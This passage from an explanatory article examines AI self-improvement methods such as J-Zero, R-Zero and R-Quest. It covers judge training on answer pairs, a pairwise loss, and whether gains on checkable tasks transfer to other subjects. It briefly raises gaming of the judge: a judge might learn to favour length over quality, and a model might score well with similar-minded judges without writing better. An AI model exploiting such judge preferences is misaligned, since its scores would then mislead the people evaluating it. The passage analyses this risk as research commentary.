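J-Zero is designed to avoid this by training the judge along with the models that write and answer questions. Chu and colleagues train the judge on pairs of answers in which they expect one to be better because of how the system produced it. They don't train it on its own scores, because that would reinforce its mistakes.

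In some pairs, the better answer comes from the model that trains to answer questions, and the worse one from the model that trains only to write them. In others, the system breaks a question into parts, answers each part and combines the results, and it treats the combination as better than an answer written in one attempt. For each pair, training reduces

L = −ln σ(J(better) − J(worse))

where J is the judge's score and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the better answer leads by two points, it falls to 0.13.

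The combined answers may be better than anything the model can write in one attempt, which would let the judge learn to recognise quality that the model hasn't yet reached. But they won't always be better. An essay assembled from separate sections may repeat itself or lose its argument, and if combined answers tend to be longer, the judge could learn to prefer length instead of quality.

Chu and colleagues report that J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the systems they compared it with got worse after two. Those systems included R-Zero and *G-Zero* (2026), which replaces the judge's scores with comparisons between answers that the model writes with the help of hints. However, J-Zero's judge started as an existing reward model, which had already learned to prefer some answers to others. The result suggests that updating a good judge helps, but it doesn't show that a model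 can develop one by itself.

### Do the gains carry over?

Training on problems with checkable answers can improve a model in other subjects. Absolute Zero trained its two main 7-billion-parameter models only on programming puzzles, but they gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues report that models trained on programming problems collected by people gained an average of only 0.65 points. R-Zero raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on general reasoning tests by 3.8 points after three rounds of training in mathematics.

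R-Quest also practised only on mathematics, apart from learning to reject invalid questions. Li and colleagues report that its average rose from 58.8 to 62.7 percent in programming and from 28.8 to 32.8 percent in general reasoning. They chose the best round separately for each subject, so the reported gains are a little larger than a single version would achieve.

All of these tests have answer keys or software that checks the result. A model can do better on them by reading questions more carefully, following the required format or making fewer mistakes in long calculations. Some of these habits should help with writing and research too, but they don't help a model judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

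J-Zero offers more direct evidence about tasks without a reliable check. On three benchmarks of such tasks, it scored an average of 8.0 points higher than the systems Chu and colleagues compared it with, and 4.2 points higher across 11 benchmarks with checkable answers. These results are encouraging, but J-Zero was trained for both kinds of task, so they don't show that practice in mathematics improves writing. The scores on open-ended tasks also depend on the judgement of a person or model, and a model trained to score well with one judge may score well with another that has similar preferences without writing better.

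Neither Hackenburg and colleagues' study of persuasion nor Kirgis and colleagues' case studies of open-ended research compares the same model before and after training on checkable tasks, so they can't show how far the gains from that training carry over to other tasks.

In strategy and much of science, the best way to judge an idea is to try it. A model could work through an argument, find the uncertain premise that matters most to the conclusion, and ask a person or run an experiment to settle it. This would bring in new information, so the limits on learning from its own output would no longer apply. But each round of self-improvement would be much slower, because a drug trial can take years, while Python can check a puzzle in a fraction of a second.
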